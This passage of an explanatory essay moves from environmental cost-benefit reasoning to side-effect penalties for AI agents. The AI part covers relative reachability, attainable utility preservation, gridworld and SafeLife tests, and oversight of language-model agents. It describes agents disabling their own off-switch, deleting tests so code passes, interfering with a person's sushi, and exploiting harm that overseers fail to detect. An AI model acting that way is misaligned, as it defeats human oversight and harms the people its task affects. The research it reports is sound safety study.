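Other economists use the name "quasi-option value" for a different quantity. OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* defines it as the gain from waiting over the best immediate choice, which here is 26 − 24 = 2. The option value used in finance is also 2 in this case. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the environmental and financial concepts were equivalent, but Traeger shows that they generally differ. Someone who mistakenly subtracts 2 instead of 6 from the total of 4 will get a positive result and start quarrying.

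There is little evidence on how large these values are. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty about their value justified more conservation, but the result depended much more on ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. In a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the chance to learn more before committing was worth over 75% of what people would pay for the improvement, although only 158 people took part.

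The argument for waiting can also favour allowing environmental damage for now. A government that delays cutting greenhouse gas emissions may avoid spending money on equipment it turns out not to need, but the gases accumulate in the meantime and are hard to remove. When both acting and waiting are partly irreversible, we have to compare what each would make impossible later.

### How much does a loss in a hundred years count?

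Economists usually reduce later gains and losses by a fixed percentage for each year of delay, which they call discounting. At a rate r, a loss of 100 in t years counts as 100/(1 + r)ᵗ today. For a loss a century away, the choice of rate matters enormously:

| Discount rate | What a loss of 100 in a century counts as today |
|---|---|
| 1% | 37 |
| 3% | 5 |
| 5% | 0.8 |

A common way to choose the rate is a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

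r = δ + η × g

Here g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, where consumption covers everything people use. As in the distributional weights, η is how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If consumption grows by 2% a year, people will be twice as rich in 35 years. With η at 1, an extra pound will then do half as much good as it does now. If people were going to get poorer, g would be negative and this part of the formula would make their losses count for more.

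The other term, δ (delta), is the rate of pure time preference. It reduces the weight given to people's welfare just because they live later, even if they are no richer than we are.

The British government adds a further term, L, for risks such as a catastrophe that wipes out a project's benefits. HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*, published in June 2026, lists the values then in use as 0.5% for δ, 1% for L, 1 for η and 2% for g. Together they produce 3.5%, the rate HM Treasury (2025) gives for the first 30 years of a project.

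The growth term is needed only when we measure losses in money. N(G) adds up utilities, and a household's loss in a hundred years, if measured in utility, already takes its wealth into account. Discounting for growth as well would count that wealth twice. The only remaining reasons to discount are δ and the chance that nobody will be there to suffer the loss. A δ of 0.5% alone reduces a utility loss of 100 in a century to 61.

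Money values can also change with scarcity. If wild marshes become scarcer and the value of each one rises by 2% a year, a discount rate of 3% has nearly the same effect as a rate of 1%. For a marsh worth £100 today, the discounted value a century from now would then be about £38 instead of £5.

### The dispute over pure time preference

Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments only because they are later. A flood does as much harm in 2126 as in 2026, and nobody chooses when to be born. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government took this view and set δ, the annual discount rate on utility, at 0.1%, solely to allow for the chance of human extinction. The economist William Nordhaus used 1.5% in his climate model at the time, partly so that the model would match the interest rates people actually accept. A utility loss of 100 a century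 from now counts as about 90 at Stern's rate and 23 at Nordhaus's.

Interest rates are good evidence of how people trade their own consumption now against their own consumption later, but they may not show how much we should care about people who aren't born yet and so can't lend or borrow.

A better argument for a positive rate is that a zero rate seems to require too much sacrifice from the present generation. Suppose a sacrifice now gives later people a gain of 1 every year forever. If δ is zero, those gains eventually outweigh a sacrifice of any size, but if δ is 1%, they are worth about 100 in total.

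We could answer that this is a reason to limit what people have to sacrifice, rather than to think later people matter less. In *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves separates the question of which outcome is better from what someone ought to do. On some moral views, people may give some priority to themselves and their families even when another choice would produce a better outcome. If that is right, the present generation could refuse an enormous sacrifice and still give later people's welfare full weight in the total.

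The British figure of 0.5% for δ is the median answer from a survey of experts, according to Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020). A median is a reasonable political compromise, but it isn't evidence about how much later people matter. CETEx, a research centre, recommended that the Treasury set δ to zero. This would lower the discount rate only from 3.5% to 3%, because the other terms make up the rest.

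In *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, Tarsney objects to using any discount rate for climate policy. The rate's growth term uses time as a stand-in for wealth, but a drought in 2100 may hit farmers who are poorer than the average person today. Estimating how well off the victims will be and weighting their losses accordingly would be more accurate, but it requires forecasting who they will be.

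### When the worst cases dominate

In most calculations we can ignore extremely unlikely disasters because their probability shrinks faster than their size grows, but sometimes it doesn't. Suppose a flood that does 10 units of damage has a probability of 0.1, one that does 100 units has a probability of 0.01, one that does 1,000 units has a probability of 0.001, and so on without end. Each size of flood adds 1 to the expected loss, so the expected loss is infinite. If each flood were instead twenty times less likely than the one before, they would add 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the expected loss would be 2.

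A probability distribution has a fat tail if outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get more extreme. The normal distribution, or bell curve, has thin tails. A result more than three standard deviations above its average occurs only 0.13% of the time (Conte and Kelly, 2021), and results further out become rare extremely fast.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that we can't rule out fat tails when the climate is at stake. He asked how much consumption people today should give up so that people in about two centuries have one extra unit for certain. His "dismal theorem" states that this amount can grow without limit. It depends on three assumptions:

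- An extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable without limit as people become poorer.
- There is no firm lower limit on how poor a catastrophe could make them.
- We have to estimate how widely outcomes vary from a limited amount of data, and we don't know enough beforehand to rule out very wide variation.

If we knew exactly how much the growth of consumption varies, a bell curve might describe that growth well. But if we are unsure how much it varies, we have to average over many bell curves, some of them very wide, and the average has a fat tail.

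We can measure a catastrophe by how many times it cuts consumption to a tenth. With η at 2, each cut makes an extra unit of consumption a hundred times as valuable. If the chance of at least n cuts is proportional to 1/n¹⁰, two cuts are 1,024 times less likely than one, which more than offsets the extra value. But three cuts are only about 58 times less likely than two, which doesn't offset the next hundredfold increase. From there on, each further cut adds more to the average value of an extra unit than the one before, so that average has no limit. More data would raise the power above 10, but this would only delay the point at which the additions start to grow.

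Weitzman then set a floor on consumption, based on how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. With η at 2, the floor is about 1% of present consumption if they value civilisation at 100 times their yearly consumption, and 0.1% if they value it at 1,000 times. The answer is no longer infinite, but it depends heavily on a floor that nobody knows how to set. He raised the same objection to leaving out the worst cases, because the result then depends on which cases are left out.

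### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, thought Weitzman's assumptions were too strong. Suppose deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion. If having no consumption at all were infinitely bad, we should pay even if the chance of an impact were 1 in 10²⁰. If we instead put a finite value of $10,000 trillion on everything we would lose, removing that risk is worth a hundredth of a cent. At that valuation, the $10 trillion is worth spending only if the chance of an impact is above 1 in 1,000.

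Nordhaus also used 400,000 years of data from Antarctic ice to estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air couldn't warm the Earth by more than about 12 °C. Weitzman's rough guess had been a 5% chance of more than 10 °C and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C. Nordhaus pointed out that Weitzman got these figures partly by averaging the extreme estimates from separate studies, when combining the studies would have narrowed the range. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that a doubling would very likely cause between 2 and 5 °C of warming, but that range leaves out some of the slow releases of gas from thawing soil that Weitzman had included.

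Nordhaus then looked at economic disasters in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of its usual level is proportional to cᵏ. A disaster that leaves a tenth as much consumption is then 10ᵏ times less likely, but it makes an extra unit of consumption 10^η times as valuable. The average value of an extra unit is therefore finite if η is below k. Nordhaus took k to be about 3 and concluded that η would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to apply. The calculation here puts the threshold at 3, because his estimates describe the chance of falling below a given level. Both thresholds are above the usual value of η, which is about 2. But for disasters that cut output by more than 70%, his estimate of k was only 2.4, with a wide margin of error, so the evidence is weakest for the disasters that matter most. These disasters were also in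 single countries, which, unlike the whole planet, could trade with the rest of the world and receive aid.

Nordhaus's strongest point may be that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing we do can prevent the very worst outcomes, they are equally bad under every plan and can't help us choose one. He still thought rare disasters deserved attention and suggested a practical test. A town deciding how far from a fault line to allow houses could plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then 1,000, then 10,000. If the safe distance soon stops changing, the town can ignore anything rarer. If the distance keeps growing, the calculation hasn't found a best plan.

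### Expected value or precaution

Precautionary rules give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would give them. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Someone who maximises expected value can accept this, since even an uncertain harm lowers expected value. Stronger versions can lead to decisions that do not maximise expected value.

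Suppose a chemical plant would benefit a town by 50 but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of poisoning its water, a loss of 100,000. The expected loss is 10, so the expected total is +40 and the town should build the plant. Under maximin, applied to the worst outcome instead of the worst-off person, the town should reject the plant, because the worst outcome is −99,950 with it and 0 without it. Minimising the largest possible regret also means rejecting the plant, because building it could leave the town 99,950 worse off than refusing it, while refusing it could leave the town at most 50 worse off than building it.

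Both precautionary rules lead to the same decision whether the chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 billion. That seems too cautious, since people accept small risks of disaster every time they get into a car.

Maximin can also lead to reckless choices. Suppose the plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident. Without the plant, the town has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an epidemic, which the plant would prevent and which would also cause a loss of 100,000. The worst case is −99,950 with the plant and −100,000 without it, so under maximin the town should build it. But the plant makes a disaster ten times as likely, and the expected total is 50 − 100 = −50 with it and −10 without it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a related objection that doing nothing often carries catastrophic risks too, so a rule against taking any such risk would forbid every option.

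The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has defended maximin for a narrower set of cases, where we have no reliable probabilities, we have little to gain beyond what the safe option gives us, and the other options could end in disaster. This is more plausible. Suppose experts put the chance of poisoning between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. With no epidemic to worry about, the expected total of building the plant is anywhere from +49 to −50. If the town can live comfortably without the 50, it seems reasonable to refuse. If the 50 would pay for a hospital the town badly needs, Gardiner's conditions don't hold.

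Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, doubts that we should use expected utility when we would have to guess both the outcomes and their probabilities. His example is a man who must choose between fighting for a cause he believes in and staying with a family that needs him. Schmidtz often recommends satisficing, which means ending the search once you find an option that is good enough. This is sensible for buying toothpaste or a house, but it helps the town less, because the town can't tell whether the plant is good enough without some idea of how likely it is to poison the water.

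### Effects nobody can foresee

The town knows which harm it fears, but some side effects can't be foreseen. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. Sparing her seems good, but one of her distant descendants is Adolf Hitler.

Ordinary choices can have consequences on this scale too. If the landowner drains the wetland, one of the workers may come home late, and he and his wife may conceive a different child than they otherwise would have. That child will meet other people and have other children. After some centuries, much of the population may consist of different people, some of whom may start wars or cure diseases. The wetland project's known total was −22, which Lenman's argument implies is tiny compared with the effects we don't know about.

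The usual reply is that the unknown effects cancel out in expectation because, for example, draining the wetland is as likely to lead to a tyrant as leaving it alone is. Suppose the long-run effect is either +1,000,000 or −1,000,000. If each has a probability of exactly 0.5, the expected effect is zero and the total is still −22. But if the good result had a probability of 0.50002, the expected effect would be +40 and the total would be +18.

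Lenman asks why we should assume that the chances are exactly equal when we know nothing about them. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves defends the assumption for cases of what she calls simple cluelessness, where we have no evidence that favours one option's distant effects over the other's. She argues that it would be arbitrary to treat those effects differently. The worker's late return is one such case, since a child conceived on one evening is no more likely to become a tyrant than a child conceived on another.

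She thinks the problem is much harder when we have reasons to expect both good and bad lasting effects but don't know how to weigh those reasons. One of her examples is giving to a charity that prevents malaria. Saving children's lives may change the size of the population, which could increase prosperity or strain resources. These reasons aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out. Draining many wetlands could raise similar questions, because growing more food might help a region develop peacefully or draw more people onto land that later floods.

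In such complex cases, we may be unable to settle on a single probability. Suppose the evidence allows any probability between 0.4999 and 0.5001 for the good long-run result. The expected long-run effect then lies between −200 and +200, and the total between −222 and +178. Learning more about the households' flood risk won't show whether the total is positive or negative. Waiting may not help either, since keeping an option open is valuable only if we expect to learn something in time.

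One reply is to make a best guess anyway. If the landowner has to choose, he can pick 0.5 and act on the −22, but another sensible person could pick 0.50005 and get +78.

Another possibility is that most effects fade. This may be true of a late dinner or a muddy road. It is harder to believe about births, which lead to more births. But a different population isn't necessarily better or worse. If the people who come to exist because of the drainage are on average as well off as the people they replace, the change in who exists doesn't affect the expected total.

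Greaves has also suggested looking for actions whose long-run effects we can predict more confidently, such as reducing the risk of human extinction. Even there, we would have to judge whether the future is likely to be good and whether our efforts might backfire.

In *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that we can't list all the possible outcomes and assign each a probability, because we haven't even conceived of many of them. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Sylvester Kollin and colleagues propose setting aside the effects we are clueless about and deciding based on the rest. The landowner would then leave the wetland alone because of the −22.

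This is close to what people already do, but they have to be careful about which effects they group together. Suppose draining the wetland will eventually make one of two distant villages 5 units better off and the other 15 units worse off, and we have no idea which. If we considered each village separately, we might set both effects aside, although together the villages are certain to lose 10 units. Someone who thinks the far future matters most may also be dissatisfied with a decision that leaves it out.

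## How can an artificial agent take account of side effects nobody listed?

A landowner who ignores the distant future still knows that floods ruin houses, but an artificial agent may not know even that unless somebody supplies the knowledge. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where the reward is a number the designer assigns to what happens. If the designer gives a robot points only for crossing a room, everything else in the room has a value of zero. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) quotes a warning by Dario Amodei and colleagues that such an objective "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment".

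Suppose a robot gets 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 1 for each step. The shortest path takes 10 steps but knocks over a vase, and the path around the vase takes 12. The robot scores 40 if it breaks the vase and 38 if it doesn't, so it learns to break it. If the vase is worth 20 points to its owner, the robot gains 2 and the owner loses 20.

The designer could subtract 20 points for a broken vase, but the robot might still run over the cat or pull a lamp off a table, and the designer would have to think of each of these in advance. Researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty that discourages damage without the designer having to list every kind.

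### A penalty for change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the general remedy as

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β (beta) sets how much that matters compared with the task. If breaking the vase counts as a change of 1 and walking around it as no change, the robot takes the longer path when β is more than 2. A kitchen robot that gets 50 points for an omelette has to break two eggs, a change of 2, so it cooks if β is below 25. A flat ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette, however much anyone wanted it.

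The harder part is choosing d. Counting how many things are different would treat pushing a box one square the same as wedging it in a corner, although the robot can reverse only the first. Some earlier methods penalised a robot for making it hard to get back to the starting state. A robot that has broken one of a hundred vases can never get back, so its penalty is already at the maximum and gives it no reason to spare the other ninety-nine.

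Relative reachability avoids this by looking at every state the robot might want to reach. Write R(x, s) for how easily the robot can get from state x to state s. It is 1 if the robot is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and in between it falls with the number of steps. Then

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(current, s))

where |S| is the number of possible states. Suppose a room has two vases, and ignore distances and the robot's own position. Each vase can be whole or broken, which makes four states, and the robot can reach all four at the start. After it breaks one vase it can reach only two, so d is 0.5. After it breaks both it can reach only one, and d is 0.75.

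The penalty grows with the damage, but not in proportion to it. In a room with a hundred vases, the first breakage again puts half of all states out of reach, the second puts half of the remaining states out of reach, and the tenth adds less than 0.001 to the penalty. A net total would normally count the tenth vase about as much as the first. The formula also counts a jam jar as much as a Ming vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving larger weights to the states people value, which a program might learn from human feedback, but that would bring back some of the work the measure saves.

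Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues introduced, replaces states with goals. The designer gives the robot some extra goals, which can be random, and the robot learns how well it could pursue each of them. In a simple version, its reward for an action is

task reward − λ × average of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

where Qᵢ is the most reward the robot could expect from extra goal i after that action. Suppose there are three extra goals. If the robot stands still it could earn 10, 8 and 6 points from them, and if it knocks over the vase it could earn 0, 8 and 5. The changes are 10, 0 and 1, which average about 3.7. With λ at 1, the penalty is more than the two points the robot saves by taking the shorter path.

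Random goals can protect a vase because many goals depend on the same things. Spilt paint gets in the way of any goal that requires a clean floor, and a broken machine gets in the way of any goal that requires something the machine makes. In one test, five random goals were enough.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If it penalised only losses, a robot could disable its own off-switch without a penalty, because a robot that nobody can switch off has more options. But the formula also penalises improvements that everyone would welcome.

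A third approach, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, adds a reward for leaving the world in a state where the robot could still do other jobs:

extra reward at the end of the task = β × Σ F(i) × γ^Nᵢ

F(i) is the probability that the next job is i, Nᵢ is the number of steps it would take, and γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1. A job that has become impossible adds nothing. A robot that breaks a vase therefore loses the credit for putting flowers in it later, even though nobody mentioned flowers.

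### Taking the sushi away and putting the vase back

The choice of baseline matters here as it does for human side effects. Suppose the vase is now on a conveyor belt and will fall off the end and break. The robot gets 50 points for taking it off.

If the baseline is the starting state, every irreversible change counts against the robot, whoever causes it. A robot with some other job would then have a reason to save the vase, but also a reason to prevent irreversible changes that people want. Krakovna and colleagues also put a dish of sushi on the belt and a hungry person at the end of it. Eating the sushi is irreversible too, so robots that used relative reachability or attainable utility with this baseline took it away.

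If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot never acted, the robot lets the person eat. But the vase breaks in this baseline, so after the rescue the room differs from the baseline for as long as the vase is whole, and the robot can lose points at every step. It therefore collects its 50 points, puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break.

The stepwise baseline compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so the robot gains nothing by putting it back. But this baseline can miss delayed harm. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact when the robot lets go, and by the time it lands, doing nothing would no longer save it. To catch this, the program can simulate the results of letting go and of holding on, with the robot idle afterwards in both cases.

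Even the simulation doesn't always help. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that has to open the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation predicts this when the robot opens the door, so the robot receives the penalty then, whether or not it later closes the door, and has no reason to use a step to close it. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing with a baseline in which the robot does nothing from the start, since the vase is intact in that baseline and the robot has a reason to close the door.

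That baseline led the other robot to put its vase back on the belt. Closing the door and replacing the vase both bring the room closer to how it would have been without the robot. We approve of closing the door because it prevents a harm, but object to replacing the vase because it cancels a benefit, and a measure that penalises all change can't distinguish the two. A measure that penalises only lost options can do better, because a robot that has saved the vase could still break it and so has lost no options. But if the measure also counts how many steps things take, it penalises saving the vase again, because breaking it now takes longer than it would have done.

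Doing nothing isn't always harmless either. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) points out that a driver who compares the effects of her actions at each moment with those of doing nothing might take her hands off the wheel. On a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, and spilling someone's coffee hardly matters compared with that.

### Tests in small grids

Turner and colleagues tested different versions of the penalty in five gridworlds, simple simulations in which a robot moves one square at a time. The robot could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on the belt, or block a pallet on its way to someone.

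| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | harm | harm | harm | no harm | no harm |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | no harm | no harm | no harm | no harm | no harm |
| Attainable utility, starting state | no harm | no harm | harm | no harm | harm |
| Attainable utility, inaction from the start | no harm | no harm | no harm | harm | no harm |
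| Attainable utility, only losses count | no harm | no harm | harm | no harm | no harm |
| Relative reachability, inaction from the start | no harm | no harm | harm | harm | no harm |

The version that avoided every harm had a perfect model of its world and could look nine steps ahead, but a version that learned without a model still disabled the off-switch. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability might have done as well with the stepwise baseline and a penalty for gains, so the table is better evidence about baselines than about which of the two measures is superior.

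In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had a robot collect coins in a room with boxes. It could reach the coins faster by pushing boxes into places from which it could never retrieve them. In a room with three boxes, the robot did this to all three when there was no penalty. Rewarding it for being able to return to the start made no difference, because taking a coin is already irreversible. Rewarding it for being able to complete possible future tasks cut the average to about one box. In a room with two boxes, an exact calculation of that reward cut the number from two to zero, but with three boxes the calculation needed more memory than the computer had.

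They also returned to the sushi example. A robot with an approximate future-task reward interfered with the dish 0.64 times per run on average, because an eaten dish is no use for later tasks. They then changed the reward so that a future task counted for no more than it would have if the robot had done nothing, and for less if the robot had made it harder. Interference fell to 0.05 times per run.

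### SafeLife

A robot that succeeds in five tiny rooms may have a method that works only in those rooms. Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife as a harder test, with randomly generated levels. SafeLife uses the Game of Life, a grid in which every cell is alive or dead. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two living neighbours or more than three. One careless move can therefore cause changes that spread across the grid.

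The agent gets points for building patterns in some places or removing red cells from others. Green patterns stand for things nobody mentioned, and they don't affect the reward. At the end, the test compares the green cells with how they would have looked if the agent had done nothing. Since some levels contain random growth, it averages both outcomes over 1,000 time steps. It then measures how far cells would have to move to turn one average into the other, with an extra penalty for cells that appeared or disappeared. Wainwright and Eckersley insist that designers mustn't use this score in training, because the agent would learn only to avoid green cells.

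Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single extra goal. The agent first moved around at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to summarise each view of the grid as one number. The extra goal was simply to make that number large. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could do this, and only then started on its real task with the penalty in place. Compared with an agent that learned by the same method without a penalty, it did as follows:

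| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% as much | somewhat higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% as much | about the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% as much | lower |
| Build patterns beside random growth | 39% as much | 11% higher |

Surprisingly, a penalty could raise the reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide the agent's learning, since an agent with unlimited training would be unlikely to do better at its task by attending to something else.

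They also tested a cruder penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. In the three tasks without random growth, this penalty prevented at least as many side effects, but the agent earned less. With random growth, where cells change constantly whatever the agent does, the agent wandered about and usually earned nothing.

These results are encouraging for a method that includes no information about green cells. But the test used the same levels as training, and side effects tended to increase when there were more levels to learn. With a heavy enough penalty, the agent stopped moving. The penalty also does little to prevent damage while the agent is still learning, which matters more for a robot in a real house than for a program in a grid.

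### Counting what others gain and lose

All three measures are about what the robot itself can do. Suppose a household robot puts an old woman's glasses on a high shelf. The robot can reach the shelf easily, so it has lost almost no options, but she can't read until somebody comes to help. The measures protect people only to the extent that a loss for them is also a loss for the robot.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, include other agents directly. While the robot works, it gets its usual reward. When it finishes, it also gets a share of the reward that others can expect from the state it leaves behind. If Vᵢ is the reward that agent i can expect, the robot maximises

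α₁ × its own reward + Σ αᵢ × expected Vᵢ

The α's are called "caring coefficients". If each agent's reward measures its utility on a common scale, and nobody discounts later rewards, these coefficients serve as the weights in N(G). The formula can rank the plans without a baseline.

This also solves the conveyor belt problem. The rescued vase is a gain for its owner, so the robot has no reason to put it back. The sushi is worth more to the diner than to the robot, so the robot leaves it alone. But the robot has to be told, or find out, that the diner wants the sushi.

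In one experiment, two agents each had to make a box in a factory, and there was only one key. The second followed fixed rules, and the first learned what to do with different coefficients for the second agent's reward:

| Coefficient | What the first agent does | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | returns the key afterwards | −25 | −33 | −58 |
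| Above 1 | lets the other go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 by returning the key and spares the second a loss of 90, so a coefficient just above 1/90 is enough to make it return the key. When avoiding harm takes little sacrifice, a very small amount of concern can prevent most of it. With a coefficient above 1, the first agent gives up 8 so that the second can gain 8, which leaves the total unchanged.

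Too much concern for others can lower the total. In another example, a gardener loses 20 whenever somebody walks through his garden. If the robot's coefficient for the gardener is 10, the robot goes around the garden and also gives up 50 to build a fence, which forces a third agent to go around too. If that agent would have crossed the garden once, the fence prevents a loss of 20 but causes a loss of 50 plus whatever the third agent loses by the detour.

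Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tried counting only losses, so that the robot avoids harming others but gets no credit for helping them. When several agents wanted to play with a doll, a robot that counted both gains and losses moved it closer to most of them. A robot that counted only losses left the doll in place, because moving it would have put it further from one of them.

The weak point is how the robot learns what others want. The method needs a list of possible values for other agents, with probabilities, and the paper doesn't explain how to obtain a realistic one. The paper also acknowledges that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, which is the old problem of finding a common unit. Others' losses count against the robot only when it finishes, so it may do better by never finishing. This provably can't happen if the robot loses some reward at every step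 and doesn't discount the future.

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes a method that needs less information. The agent estimates what others gain or lose by calculating the reward it would get in their place. This may work between two similar robots that both need to recharge, but a robot that doesn't eat would still assign no value to the diner's sushi.

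Klassen and colleagues, whose work on planning supplied the earlier definition of a side effect, also consider what a plan prevents other agents from doing. A robot that takes the only key home may ruin another agent's plan or leave that agent with no way to reach its goal. The researchers treat such losses as costs, so an ordinary cost-minimising planner can avoid them. The planner needs information only about what other agents might want to do and what actions they can take, which is easier to find out than how much each goal is worth. But unless someone weights the goals, the planner will give a spoilt picnic the same weight as a flooded house.

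Considerate agents come closest to measuring net total benefit, but they need the most information about the people affected. Attainable utility preservation needs no such information, so it may be more useful where the designer can't predict who will be there. However, it doesn't distinguish changes that help those people from changes that harm them.

### Agents that use language models

The robots in these experiments had a handful of possible moves. An agent that uses a language model to plan and act, for example by editing a company's software, has far more ways to do damage. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to such agents. Instead of random goals they use overseers, which can be smaller language models or simple automatic checks. Each overseer gives a score to every action the agent proposes and to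 a cautious default such as doing nothing. The penalty Δ (delta) for an action is the sum of the differences between its scores and the default's scores, and the system picks the action with the highest

agent's own score − λ × Δ

Suppose an agent has to make a program pass its tests. Deleting the tests scores 10 on the agent's own goal and has a penalty of 6, while repairing the program scores 8 and has a penalty of 1. Doing nothing scores 0 and has no penalty. If λ, the weight on the penalty, is 0.2, the agent deletes the tests, because that nets 8.8 and the repair nets 7.8. If λ is 0.5, it repairs the program, which nets 7.5 compared with 7 for deleting the tests. If λ is 10, it does nothing, because both other options net less than 0.

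The earlier methods left the designer to choose λ, but here it changes as the agent works. Suppose the designer will tolerate harm in 5% of actions and sets the size of the adjustments at 0.1. After a harmful action λ rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.095, and after a harmless one it falls by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful one, so λ ends where it started if 1 action in 20, or 5%, is harmful. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm won't exceed the target, even in situations chosen to be as difficult as possible, provided the default is safe enough.

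They tested the method on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of coding tasks from real software projects, with weaker overseers supervising a strong agent that deliberately misbehaved. They also tested it on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that record unethical choices. In both, the rate of violations was close to the target, and in the games the agent kept most of its reward.

The guarantee covers only detected harm, because the system needs a signal after each action that shows whether the action did damage. If the agent deletes a file that nobody misses until next year, the signal shows no harm, λ falls by 0.005, and the agent becomes slightly less cautious. The overseers may still object to deleting files in general, but the value is again zero for a harm that neither they nor the signal detects.

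## Does the total settle whether pursuing a goal is rational?

Suppose the landowner accepts the figures in the wetland table and knows that draining the wetland would bring him 50, that the total is −22, and that counting the birds can only lower it. If he drains it anyway, he does more harm than good, but is he also irrational? A positive total raises the reverse question. With fourteen households the total is +2, but those households might still object that this doesn't entitle him to flood them.

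### Can an end be irrational?

Substantive rationality, unlike instrumental rationality, covers a person's ends as well as their means, so a person can be substantively irrational by pursuing a goal that isn't worth pursuing.

David Hume recognised only instrumental rationality. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he allowed that we can criticise a desire that rests on a false belief, or an action that is a poor way to get what we want. He wrote that otherwise it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. A Humean could call the landowner irrational if the soil were too acidic for wheat and he had ignored the evidence, or if he wanted his neighbours' friendship more than the wheat. But if he has his facts right and doesn't care about the neighbours, the flood gives a Humean no reason to call him irrational.

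Many decision theorists agree. Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, quotes the economist Maurice Allais, who held that "ends are completely arbitrary" as long as they are consistent. Even consistency can be hard to achieve. In an experiment that Kim describes, most students chose a job paying $36,500 with 5 days of holiday over one paying $31,500 with 15 days. But when asked what salary would make a job with 5 days of holiday exactly as good as the lower-paid job, most named more than $36,500, which implies that they preferred the lower-paid job. Kim concludes that rationality must also cover how people form their preferences. The landowner's preference for wheat may also depend on how the question is put, but correcting that wouldn't make him care about the village.

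Wedgwood departs further from Hume in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, arguing that a rational choice maximises expected goodness, where goodness is objective and doesn't depend on the agent's preferences. On this view, the landowner is irrational if everyone's good counts equally, but he may not be if a person's own good can properly count for more in his own choices.

### Sidgwick's divided reason

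Henry Sidgwick thought reason supports both answers. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he found it reasonable for a person to seek his own greatest happiness. He found it just as reasonable to seek everyone's, because from the point of view of the universe nobody's good matters more than anyone else's. The landowner should drain the wetland under the first principle and leave it alone under the second, and Sidgwick couldn't find a further principle to decide between them. The conflict would disappear if God rewarded people for doing what is best for everyone, but Sidgwick didn't think ethics could prove that God does. A charge of 72 for draining the wetland would also remove the conflict in this case, though it wouldn't show which principle is right without a charge.

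Sidgwick had an argument against some egoists. If the landowner claims that his gain is good for the world, he has to admit that the village's larger loss is bad in the same sense. But he might claim only that he has reason to pursue his own good. Sidgwick saw no contradiction in that, since the landowner is a different person from the villagers and will live only his own life.

### Reasons that apply to anyone

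Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that even this more careful egoist is mistaken. He started from prudence. Someone who will need to speak Italian in six weeks has a reason to start learning it today, even if he doesn't want to yet. To deny this, he would have to treat the present as the only time that matters, although it is just one time among others. Nagel thought that someone who sees no reason to prevent another person's pain makes a similar mistake, because he is just one person among others.

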